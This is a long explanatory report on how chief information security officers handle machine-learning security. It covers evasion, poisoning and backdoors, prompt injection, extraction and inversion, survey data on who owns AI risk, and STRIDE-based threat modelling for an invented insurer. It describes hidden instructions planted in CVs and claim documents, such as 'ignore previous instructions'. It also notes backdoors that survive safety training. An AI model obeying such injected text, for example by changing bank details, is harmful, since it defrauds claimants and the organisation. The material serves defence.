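# Chief information security officers and AI development: threat modelling, security metrics and validation across the life cycle of machine-learning systems

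## Why machine-learning systems strain conventional security practice

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for the security of an organisation's information and systems. According to *4.7 Chief Information Security Officer (CISO)*, a page of US government guidance, federal law lists agencies' security duties without telling them how to run their programmes, so no two CISO roles are exactly the same. New York has more specific rules for financial companies. *Cybersecurity governance*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires each covered company to designate a CISO, who must report in writing to its senior governing body at least once a year.

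Most of what CISOs do developed around software that people write line by line. Much of a machine-learning system's behaviour instead comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a body of data. Protecting such systems from attack and misuse is called AI security, which is distinct from using AI to defend other systems. AI security draws on most of the older methods, but some of them are poorly suited to machine-learning systems.

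An invented insurer serves as an example here. Its claims service contains two models: an image classifier that flags possibly fraudulent photographs of damage, and a language-model assistant that reads claim documents and summarises them for staff. Any figures for the insurer are illustrative.

### The conventional tools

An asset inventory lists the organisation's systems, software and data, with an owner for each. A threat model is a structured account of who could attack what, by what route, and what the organisation will do about it. Patching replaces faulty code with corrected code, usually after the supplier announces a flaw. In a penetration test, testers try to break in and report the openings they find. Change control means nobody alters a live system without a record, a review and a way to undo the change. Incident response covers detecting an attack, containing it, removing its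 cause and restoring service.

Several of these are legal duties for some firms. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations have separate sections on vulnerability management, audit trails, asset management and incident response plans. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, says New York requires the inventory to be "complete, accurate, and documented", and ComplianceForge, a compliance vendor, lists the penetration tests as annual.

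All six tools rely on the assumption that software's behaviour comes from its code and changes only when somebody changes the code. Engineers know this is too simple, because configuration, timing and hardware also affect behaviour, but it is accurate enough for a payroll system.

### From data to connected tools

The fraud classifier is trained on old claim photographs that claims staff have labelled honest or fraudulent. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The final parameter values are called the model weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of the file can run it. Serving means putting the weights behind an interface so that other software can send an image and get a score back.

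A large language model goes through the same stages on a larger scale, and usually in several companies' hands. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe the usual pipeline in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). A developer pre-trains a foundation model on text from many internet sources to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of example answers and human comparisons between answers. Other firms build applications on the model by adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each user's text) and often a store of documents from which software retrieves passages relevant to each question. They may also connect tools so that the model's output can query a database or send an email. A model that acts through tools with some freedom to choose the steps is called an agent.

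Each stage leaves assets behind, and in the claims service they sit in different hands.

| Stage | Fraud classifier, which the insurer trains | Document assistant, which runs on a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Claim photographs, fraud labels, records of where each image came from | Web text, example answers and human comparisons, all with the supplier |
| Training | Training code, settings, intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints) | The same, out of the insurer's sight |
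| Weights | A file that the insurer owns | A file that the supplier keeps |
| Serving | An internal interface, logs of scores | System prompt, document store, access keys, logs of questions and answers |
| Connected tools | The queue that sends flagged claims to investigators | Permissions and credentials for the claims database and for email |

### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued it in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. It was meant to give security practitioners and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, because they had been using different words for the same things. The taxonomy sorts attacks by type of system, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Six of its terms recur throughout AI security, and *ISO/IEC 27090*, an international standard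 published in October 2026, covers the same six.

Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the textbook version the attacker knows the model *f* and looks for the smallest change δ that pushes an image *x* into a class *t* of the attacker's choosing:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

Attackers who can only send queries and see the answers can also craft inputs that fool a model, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Real attackers often use simpler techniques. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. An insurer that accepts uploaded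 photos should probably address blurring before optimised attacks.

Poisoning is tampering with training data or a model so that the resulting model misbehaves. In the BadNets attack of 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any image containing the patch to it. Ordinary images lack the patch, so the classifier's performance on them reveals little about the attack.

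Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as content but follows as an instruction. The attacker may be a user who types the text directly or a third party who plants it where the model will later read it, which is called indirect prompt injection. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. A repair estimate in the claims service could contain a similar instruction.

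Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models whose internals were secret and recovered the width of the models' internal representations and one complete layer of weights, up to symmetries. According to work reviewed by Vassilev and colleagues, querying cannot produce a full and exact copy, but attackers may not need one. They often use extraction to prepare for another attack, because a partial copy lets them develop evasion attacks on their own computers.

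In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The method that needs the least computation, from Yeom and colleagues, works because training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses. The attacker computes the model's loss on the target record and guesses "member" if it is below the average loss of the training examples. If the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess of "member" reveals that the person has the disease.

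Model inversion uses a trained model to infer what its training data looked like. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced it with an attack that reconstructs a representative example of a class. The reconstructed images resemble the training images in meaning, but the method cannot recover the training records themselves. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a form of data reconstruction. An attacker who used it on the insurer's classifier might get something like a typical "fraudulent" photograph, but not a picture of any particular claimant's car.

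### Where the tools stop fitting

Problems arise first with the inventory, because much of what shapes a foundation model belongs to no one in the supply chain. A published dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked web domains and replace the content. An inventory that records only the list would not show the change. Publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of each file for downloaders to check, but an insurer that rents a finished model has no such list to check.

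Threat modellers usually mark trust boundaries, the points where data or instructions pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component, and put a control at each one. There is no place for such a control inside a language model's prompt. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions and untrusted documents in one stream, and it only predicts the next token. Researchers mark off untrusted text, try to detect attacks, and train models to give priority to the developer's instructions. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C doubts that they will ever prevent prompt injection entirely.

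He argues from how the models work, not from measurements, and hedges his claim with "may". Vassilev and colleagues surveyed the defences and give much the same practical advice, which is to design the system on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. On that assumption, the threat model has to assess the worst case as though the attacker controlled the model's tools directly. If the assistant can change a claimant's bank details, anyone who sends it a document may be able to change them too.

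A software patch corrects a fault at a specific place in the code, but when the insurer's fraud classifier passes a doctored photograph, every line of its code may be correct. The insurer can generate such attacks, label them correctly and train on them. This method, called adversarial training, is among the better defences against evasion, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Further training may not remove backdoors of the BadNets kind, since researchers have built some that survive both fine-tuning by the customer and additional safety training. Nobody can read through a file of weights for vulnerabilities the way a reviewer reads open-source code. Blocking known bad phrases is the nearest thing to a quick patch for prompt injection, but it helps little because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. Repairing a model in effect produces a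 new model. A software patch can break things too, but a reviewer can at least see which lines changed.

Penetration tests are less reliable for machine-learning systems because the failures are statistical. Suppose a hidden instruction in a claim document works once in a hundred tries, and that tries are independent. A tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), while a fraud ring that submits 200 documents has an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A clean test report and a successful fraud are therefore both likely. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck can find. Research on published defences supports this warning: Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 of the evasion defences they examined by designing attacks for each one. The machine-learning algorithms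 in common use also have no security proofs comparable to those that cryptographers can sometimes give for a method under stated conditions.

Change control has a different weakness, because a system's behaviour can change even when the organisation has changed nothing. Vassilev and colleagues write that an evaluation applies only to the time when it was done, and that its result may shift when new attacks appear, when developers collect more data after training, or when they improve the model's capabilities. If the supplier of a rented model improves it, the insurer's prompt, code and settings stay the same and its change log stays empty, but the assistant may respond differently to the document that the testers used in the spring. Models that keep learning from incoming data have the same problem even without a supplier. Attackers once submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware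 family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files. The service updated itself on those samples and began to misclassify the family.

Even a logged change can look too trivial to review. Most teams would treat quantisation, for example, as packaging, because it only stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare a language model to appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantised with common methods.

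The first difficulty in incident response is knowing that an incident has occurred. Poisoning that degrades a whole model shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but poisoning aimed at a handful of inputs generally doesn't. Evasion is also hard to detect. Tramèr has shown that building a detector for adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them. Once a team knows of a poisoning attack, it can use poison forensics to trace the attack to the training samples responsible. Removing the cause may then require retraining the model, and the insurer would need another way to handle claims in the meantime, most likely with human staff.

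### What carries over

AI systems are software on computers and networks, and they inherit the usual weaknesses of both. Much of NIST's work starts from this premise. The project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), still a preliminary draft, similarly adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

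Existing theory is enough for access control, which governs who can alter the fraud labels or copy the weights, and which accounts may query the model. Limiting the number of queries slows extraction, although a determined and well-funded attacker can get round the limits. For language models, David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a claimant's estimate should then have no more access to the claims database than the claimant has. This applies the old principle of least privilege, and it limits the assistant's access even if a prompt injection succeeds.

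Vassilev and colleagues mention segregated designs that use several language models with different permissions, or that let a model access untrustworthy sources only through a narrow interface. In a claims service, for example, the component that reads strangers' documents would have no route to the component that issues payments.

Logging also applies to machine-learning systems, but there is more to store. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so repeated failed tool calls may be the earliest sign of an attack.

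Backups matter as much for the training data and checkpoints as for the claims database. If the insurer discovers that someone has been tampering with its fraud labels since March, it can retrain from February's copy, provided it kept one and can show that nobody had altered it. It cannot retrain the assistant this way because the supplier holds the weights, and whether last month's version is still available depends on the contract.

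## Who is responsible for AI security in an organisation

The insurer's CISO may never have seen the contract that determines whether the company can go back to last month's version of its AI assistant. The claims department wanted the assistant, the IT department connected it and the lawyers negotiated the terms. If it then leaks a claimant's medical history, each of them can say with some justification that somebody else is responsible. Surveys do little to clarify who is responsible, since their figures for CISOs with responsibility for AI range from 7% to 96%.

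### Securing, governing and answering for harm

That range comes partly from treating three responsibilities as one. Securing an AI system means protecting its data, weights, prompts and connected tools. AI governance means deciding which uses of AI the organisation allows, on what terms, and who accepts the remaining risk. Answering for harm means being the person the board, a regulator or a court holds to account when a system causes a loss.

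In the claims service, security and governance can fall to different people. Keeping a hidden instruction in a repair estimate from reaching the payments database is a security task, while deciding whether the assistant may read medical reports at all is a governance task. The insurer can also harm people without anyone attacking its systems. For example, if the fraud classifier wrongly flags a series of honest claimants because their phones take grainy photographs, even flawless security work would not have prevented the harm.

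### What the surveys found

Most of the organisations behind the surveys sell something to CISOs or their staff. IANS, which sells research and advice to security executives, and the recruiter Artico Search published the newest figures on 20 October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported them. Splunk, which published *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), makes security-monitoring software. HackerOne, which published *The 15% Advantage* (2025), sells security testing by outside hackers. Acuvity, which sells AI security products, ran a survey that now appears under the name of another vendor, Proofpoint, as *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025).

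ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and risk and security staff, polled people in those fields. *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) presents a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, but Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

Acuvity's report gives the full wording of its survey question. For the other surveys, the table describes each finding in the sponsor's or magazine's words.

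| Sponsor | Who answered | Responsibility | Question or finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, in Infosecurity Magazine | Organisations in three revenue bands; the magazine gives no sample size | Governing | Who holds primary accountability for enterprise AI governance | CISO: 7% of large firms ($10bn or more), 11% of medium ($1bn to $10bn), 26% of small |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs in nine countries, July and August 2025 | Governing | "responsible for AI governance and risk management" | 96% |
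| HackerOne | 400 CISOs in four countries, April and May 2025 | Securing | "responsible for AI security" | 84% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Securing | Security teams "taking the lead in AI protection" | 53% |
| Acuvity, issued by Proofpoint | About 275 US security and technology leaders, August and September 2025 | Securing | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization? (select one only)" | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure 15%, CISO or security 14.5%, CTO or engineering 12.3%, shared 10.1% |
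| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, governance, security and privacy professionals | Answering for harm | Who is "ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error" | Board or executives 28%, CIO or CTO 18%, CISO 13%, don't know 20% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread probably arises because some surveys made respondents name one executive and others did not. Suppose 100 companies each govern AI through a committee of the CISO, the chief information officer (CIO), the chief data officer and the head of legal, and each role chairs the committee at 25 of them. All 100 CISOs could truthfully say that they were responsible for AI governance, but only the 25 who chair their committees would hold primary accountability for it. The figures from Splunk and from IANS can therefore both be right.

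Splunk describes such committees, in which CISOs help to examine which models the company uses, how developers trained them and whether they can update themselves. It concludes from the 96% figure that CISOs are the "de facto AI policy leaders", but this doesn't follow, because CISOs can sit on a committee without leading it. No role is close to dominant in the IANS data. Chief AI officers are the most common choice at large companies, with 22%, and in every revenue band 14% to 19% of organisations say that no single executive is accountable.

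The results also depend on who was surveyed. Splunk and HackerOne asked CISOs about their own jobs. Acuvity's sample included CIOs and chief data officers, the two roles that came first and second in its results. Some respondents may have named themselves, but the number is unknown without a breakdown by job title. Answers also vary by region. According to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*, half of ISACA's respondents in Oceania held boards and executive leadership accountable for harm, compared with 28% worldwide.

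These explanations work less well for the Cloud Security Alliance and Acuvity surveys. Both asked about protecting AI, in the same summer, yet 53% of the Alliance's respondents named security and only 14.5% of Acuvity's did. Acuvity's list of answers may account for some of the gap. It included three separate technology functions, which together took 56.3%, and respondents whose security team reports to the CIO could easily have chosen "CIO/IT Org". The Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, who may think first of the security team. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that they assigned AI deployment to a mixture of AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups, so they distinguished deploying AI from protecting it. Part of the gap remains unexplained.

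HackerOne is inconsistent about what its figure measures. Its report gives 84% as the share of CISOs responsible for "AI security" on one page and for "AI security and safety" on another. Its press release, *How The Top 15% of CISOs Gain the Security Edge* (2025), gives the same figure for "AI safety". Safety usually includes harm that no attacker caused, such as harm to the honest claimants with grainy photographs, and a CISO may well accept one duty without the other.

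Only one in three of the CISOs HackerOne surveyed included AI systems in their offensive testing, which imitates an attacker. Since 84% were responsible for AI security, at least about half of the sample had that responsibility but did not test AI systems in this way. Another 52% of the sample intended to start within a year. HackerOne sells such tests, which is a reason to treat the stated intentions with some caution.

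CISOs nearly always take part in governing AI, but at large companies they seldom have final authority over it. It is less clear how often they lead efforts to protect it.

### The head of AI security

IANS and Artico Search found that 65% of companies with revenue of $10bn or more have a head of AI security, but only 18% have made it a dedicated job. At the other 47%, the head of AI security also holds another leadership role.

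Among companies below $10bn, only 9% of medium ones and 6% of small ones report having a head of AI security, compared with 65% in the next band up. The gap could reflect a real difference in resources, a small number of very large companies in the sample, or different ideas of what counts as a head of AI security.

Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI is creating a premium for leaders who can bridge technical security, risk and compliance. His firm recruits such people, so it benefits if companies agree. He also advised companies to consider whether they can develop the expertise internally before hiring in an increasingly competitive market, which is sensible advice for the insurer. If its revenue is, say, $3bn, it is in the band where the post is rare, and it could give the work to whoever already runs application security. That person would need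 time set aside to test the two models and review the supplier's terms.

### Resources and personal liability

In September 2026 Proofpoint published its yearly survey, *Voice of the CISO*. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs*, 79% of the CISOs said their organisations expect them to manage AI-related risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. The survey covered 1,600 CISOs at major companies, 100 in each of 16 countries, according to TechCentral.ie.

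The sample is large, but the question measures how CISOs see their budgets, and few managers describe their budgets as generous. Yet about 86% of respondents to the same survey believed that their controls adequately covered the risks from AI, online software and modern ways of working. The shortage may be milder than the 79% suggests, or many CISOs may have too much faith in their controls.

A separate survey of 113 CISOs, IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), favours the second explanation. Two-thirds of their organisations had a stand-alone AI policy, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection. About 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority. Writing a policy takes much less work than running a programme of attack tests, so these results are roughly what one would expect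 from teams that took on AI security without extra staff.

In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The figure covers all security incidents, not only those involving AI, and it doesn't measure how many CISOs have faced lawsuits, fines or dismissal. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* says this concern is changing how security leaders document risk and report to boards, but gives no figures on the change.

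Even so, the worry is understandable when a CISO is responsible for an AI system but has no power to delay or stop it. A signed record of who accepted which risk, and on what evidence, would at least show what the CISO had told the company beforehand.

### Does a mature programme lower the risk?

IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026, with more encouraging results. CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with low-maturity programmes rated theirs at 7.8. The headline of Lagonsin's (2026) report on the survey, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, implies cause and effect. Nick Kakolowski of IANS was more careful in one respect, saying that organisations with stronger programmes "rate their risk far lower".

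Each rating is the opinion of the executive who runs the programme. A gap of 4.1 points is unlikely to be chance unless very few of the 113 had mature programmes, but it has several possible explanations. Good programmes may reduce risk. Companies with only a few simple AI systems may face less risk and also find it easier to build a mature programme. Some CISOs may feel safer because they have put in a lot of work. Most of these organisations had never attacked their own AI systems, so many of the ratings cannot rest on evidence of how those systems withstand attack.

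The insurer could learn more by hiring the same outside testers before and after it strengthens its programme. They would compare the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. If hidden instructions worked in 12 of 200 attempts before and 3 of 200 after (invented figures), the insurer would have some evidence of improvement that did not depend on the CISO's own impression.

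The survey also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic. Among the optimists, 74% said their companies had clearly defined who owns AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to report control of the AI security budget (81% against 50%) and a fully staffed security team (41% against 9%). Eighty percent of optimists rated senior leaders' understanding of AI risk as fair or good, compared with 48% of pessimists (Security Today, 2026).

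If each group had 50 members (an assumption), the 95% margin of error on the 34-point gap in ownership would be about 18 points either way, so the association is probably real but its size is uncertain. Kakolowski also makes a causal claim, that long-term confidence "comes from" leadership, accountability and capacity. The survey can't establish this, because a CISO who is optimistic by nature may rate the company's leaders and governance more favourably as well as its future. There are good reasons to define ownership clearly, but this survey does not show that it makes a company safer.

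### Who should own the risk

IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO", because security leaders combine technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments. The practical case is persuasive, since the CISO's team usually runs the access controls, logs and incident response that AI systems need, and is used to thinking about people who cheat. Acuvity's report reasonably asks whether executives who mainly manage technology operations will protect AI adequately against prompt injection or tampering with models. Splunk adds that CISOs should help to shape AI adoption because the business will adopt AI with or without them. That is a good reason to involve the CISO early, but a weaker reason to make the CISO own the risk.

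At a conference on 26 October 2026, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, argued instead that the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI but must interpret it and make sure that leaders understand who owns it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Patrick Joyce, Proofpoint's global resident CISO, told the press that CISOs "can't own the risk alone".

Incentives are the best reason for the business to own the risk. The head of claims gains from a faster assistant and can weigh the savings against the possible losses. A CISO who owned the risk would take the blame for a failure without sharing in the savings, and so would have a strong reason to reject the assistant. If the CISO also supplied the evidence, nobody else would judge whether it was good enough.

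Business owners have the opposite bias because they want to launch. They may also not understand the risks they are accepting. 85% of CISOs in Splunk's survey named low cybersecurity fluency among non-technical executives as an obstacle to working with them. Deloitte observes that no single function can manage every AI exposure, but that it should still be clear who is accountable when responsibility is shared.

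The case for business ownership is stronger, provided that the CISO can stop a system and can take a disagreement to someone more senior than the business owner. This conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives, because none of these surveys compares companies' losses under the two arrangements.

### Dividing the duties in the claims service

In TechTarget's *From security to trust*, Aaron Weismann, CISO of the health system Main Line Health, says his team owns "the risk to information", and he worries mainly about stolen data and poisoning. Legal and compliance staff look after regulation and permissions, data scientists after the accuracy of models, and product teams after adoption and efficiency. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording which teams own development, deployment and protection, and who makes decisions about AI risk.

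The insurer might divide the work as follows. The roles and the limit are illustrations.

| Problem | Who supplies evidence | Who accepts the remaining risk | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored photographs or altered fraud labels | Data scientists, on accuracy and the origin of labels; security, on attack tests | Head of claims | Head of claims or CISO |
| Hidden instructions in claim documents | Security, on attack tests; IT, on what the assistant can reach | Head of claims if the worst case is below $250,000; chief executive above that | Security officer on duty, without asking first |
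| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | Data scientists, on error rates; claims staff, on complaints | Head of claims, after legal advice | Head of claims or head of compliance |
| The supplier changes its model | Supplier, on what changed; security, on repeated tests | Head of claims | CISO |

The $250,000 limit refers to the worst case because an average can mislead. Suppose the assistant can change bank details, 50 malicious documents arrive in a year, 2% of them succeed and each success diverts a payment of $5,000. The expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $5,000 a year, which the head of claims might accept. But if a fraud ring found an instruction that worked every time, it could submit 200 documents and take $1 million. Because this exceeds the limit, the decision would go to the chief executive unless the insurer removed the assistant's permission to change bank details. The CISO's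 job is to supply both figures and explain how uncertain they are.

The insurer's evidence about the assistant comes from what its supplier discloses and from its own tests, whereas a laboratory's security chief can inspect how the laboratory guards its own model weights. Whoever negotiates the contract should therefore ask the CISO beforehand what notice of model changes the insurer needs.

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. The security officer on duty may have only minutes to act, and after a false alarm the insurer would have lost only a few hours while staff read documents by hand. The officer also needs to know how to stop the system, and 56% of ISACA's respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. To restart the assistant, the head of claims would need a written account from security of what happened and what has changed,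 and would then sign to accept the remaining risk.

If the assistant later causes harm, the head of claims answers to the chief executive for the decision to use it, and the chief executive answers to the board. The CISO is responsible for the quality of the evidence and for any security control that failed to work as described. A CISO who left a failed test out of the report would still be responsible for the omission, even if the head of claims had signed off. If the CISO and the head of claims disagree about restarting the assistant, it stays off until the chief executive has heard both and recorded a decision.

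## Threat modelling for a machine-learning system, step by step

Before the head of claims can sign to accept the assistant's remaining risk, somebody has to work out what that risk is, usually by threat modelling. In the eight steps used here, the team lists the assets, draws how data flows between them, marks the trust boundaries, lists the threats, traces how an attacker could carry out one of the worst, ranks the threats, chooses mitigations and records the risk that remains. The steps would be the same for a payroll system, but a trained model has some unfamiliar assets, and the team can easily miss attacks it has never heard of.

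### The claims service and its assets

The insurer handles 120,000 motor and home claims a year (this and all other figures for the service are illustrative). Claimants upload photographs and documents through a website. The fraud classifier gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1. Claims with a score above 0.8 go to investigators, and the rest go to claims staff. When a claim closes, staff label its photographs honest or fraudulent, and every quarter the data scientists retrain the classifier on the latest labels.

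The assistant runs on a supplier's language model. It reads repair estimates, medical reports and letters, looks up passages in the insurer's policy wordings, and writes a summary for staff. It can also query the claims database, send email and change a claimant's bank details, which saves staff some retyping.

An ordinary inventory would include the website, the database and the two models. *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 conference paper by Mauri and Damiani, sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into six groups, which their later article names as data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. The insurer's "actors" would include the people who label photographs, and its "processes" would include the quarterly retraining.

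The data group also includes two small but important files, the validation set and the test set. Training software often stops when the model's error on the validation examples rises too far, and Mauri and Damiani warn that altering a single example may be enough to end training early. An attacker who adds chosen cases to the test set can make a poor model look accurate. If the insurer keeps both files in the same folder as 400,000 ordinary photographs, with the same access rights, it should move them to a folder with tighter access.

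*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) borrows failure mode and effects analysis from engineering to find out how each asset could fail. The asset's owner answers questions such as what the asset must not do, how somebody could misuse it, and what the customer would experience if it failed. A security analyst then matches the failures to threats. For the fraud labels, the obvious failure is a label that changes from "fraudulent" to "honest". The classifier then learns to accept similar photographs, and honest customers eventually pay higher premiums.

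### Data flows and trust boundaries

Next, the team diagrams how data moves from collection to inference (using the trained model on new cases) and marks the trust boundaries along that path.

| Flow | What crosses the boundary | Check at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant to claim store | Photographs, documents | File type and size; a hash of each file on arrival |
| Claim store to classifier | Photographs | Very little, because a doctored photograph is still a valid image |
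| Staff to label store | Labels, and later changes to them | Staff login; a second person's approval for changes |
| Label store to training | The quarter's training set | Comparison with the previous quarter's labels |
| Claim store to the supplier's model | Claimants' documents, inside the prompt | Removal of hidden text, which will miss some of it |
| Assistant to database and email | Requests to read, write or send | Permissions that software outside the model enforces |

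In a different paper from May 2026, also called *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz take a similar first step. They map the data flows of a generative AI system and tag what they call "probabilistic trust boundaries", presumably because a check that depends on a model's behaviour works only some of the time.

The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out, because the insurer runs the assistant and a conventional diagram would put it inside the trusted area with the database. But a stranger's document can steer the assistant through prompt injection, so the boundary belongs between the assistant and its tools.

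### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It originated at Microsoft in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, and each threat violates one property that a secure system should have. The team checks every asset or boundary for all six.

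Mauri and Damiani keep the six threats and redefine the properties for machine learning. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who do not cite the earlier work, replace each threat with an attack on an AI system.

| Threat | Property it violates, in Mauri and Damiani's definition | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's version | Example in the claims service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity: the model verifiably produced the output | Model impersonation | A fake copy of the supplier's interface collects medical reports |
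| Tampering | Integrity: unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates | Data or model poisoning | A fraudster with a stolen login changes fraud labels |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Loss of provenance | Without logs, the insurer cannot show which version flagged a claimant |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: using the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Model inversion | An outsider works out what typical training photographs look like |
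| Denial of service | Availability: the model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Resource exhaustion | Enormous documents delay every summary and run up the supplier's bill |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Alignment bypass (getting round the model's safety training) | A hidden instruction makes the assistant change bank details |

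Mauri and Damiani's method works best for a model that the organisation trains itself, because the team starts from an asset such as labelled data and identifies the properties that asset needs and the threats to them. The 2026 method suits the assistant better. It also divides the system into five layers, from the user interface down to outside data sources, and its examples include hidden instructions in documents that a model retrieves. Separate methods such as MAESTRO cover agents with more freedom than this assistant.

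Both methods have gaps. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity covers unauthorised third parties, but a bribed claims handler who changes labels is an authorised insider. Their definition of availability is usefully broader than the 2026 one. If poisoning reduces the fraud classifier to guesswork, they would count that as a loss of availability even though every server is still running. An analyst who thinks only of exhausted resources would miss the problem.

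Evasion is the most serious omission from the 2026 table. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a software tool for testing it, but none of their six categories includes it. Classic STRIDE is no better. On Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack writes that he would not generally expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to discover perturbation attacks, a kind of evasion, unless the analysts had special training. This is one expert's opinion, but it is plausible, because an analyst who looks at the flow from claimant to classifier finds an authorised customer uploading a valid image, with no stolen password or altered record. The insurer's team should therefore use the main attacks on machine learning as a second checklist, beginning with evasion.

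Some of the definitions are exact enough to test. Mauri and Damiani consider a model *F* trained on a labelled set *f*, and a second model *F′* trained on the same set after someone has replaced one entry *e* with a random entry *r*:

$$f' = (f \setminus \{e\}) \cup \{r\}$$

The training set is confidential if a person who observes *F* can infer only as much about *e* as a person who observes *F′*. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this condition completely because it stores the training set and gives each new item the label of the closest stored item. Few useful models would meet the condition exactly, because replacing one photograph usually changes the weights a little, but testers can measure how close a model comes with membership inference attacks.

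### An attack tree

An attack tree shows more about how an attack would unfold than a list of threats does. It puts the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. Here, the goal is to have the insurer pay a claimant's money into a fraudster's bank account, and the attacker could achieve it by any one of three routes.

- Through the assistant, if all of these are true:
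  - the fraudster gets a document with a hidden instruction into a claim file;
  - the language model follows the instruction;
  - the assistant has permission to change bank details;
  - nobody confirms the new details with the claimant before payment.
- Through a staff account, if all of these are true:
  - the fraudster steals a password;
  - the account has permission to change bank details;
  - nobody confirms the new details with the claimant before payment.
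- By telephone, if both of these are true:
  - the fraudster convinces staff that they are speaking to the claimant;
  - nobody confirms the new details by ringing the number already on file.

Anyone can meet the first condition on the assistant's branch, because the website exists to accept documents. The second depends on the supplier's model, over which the insurer has little control. If the insurer removes the assistant's permission to change bank details, an attack on that branch fails whatever the model does. A telephone call to the claimant's known number blocks all three branches. Neither measure requires knowledge of machine learning, and a team that asked only how to stop prompt injection might not have thought of the telephone call.

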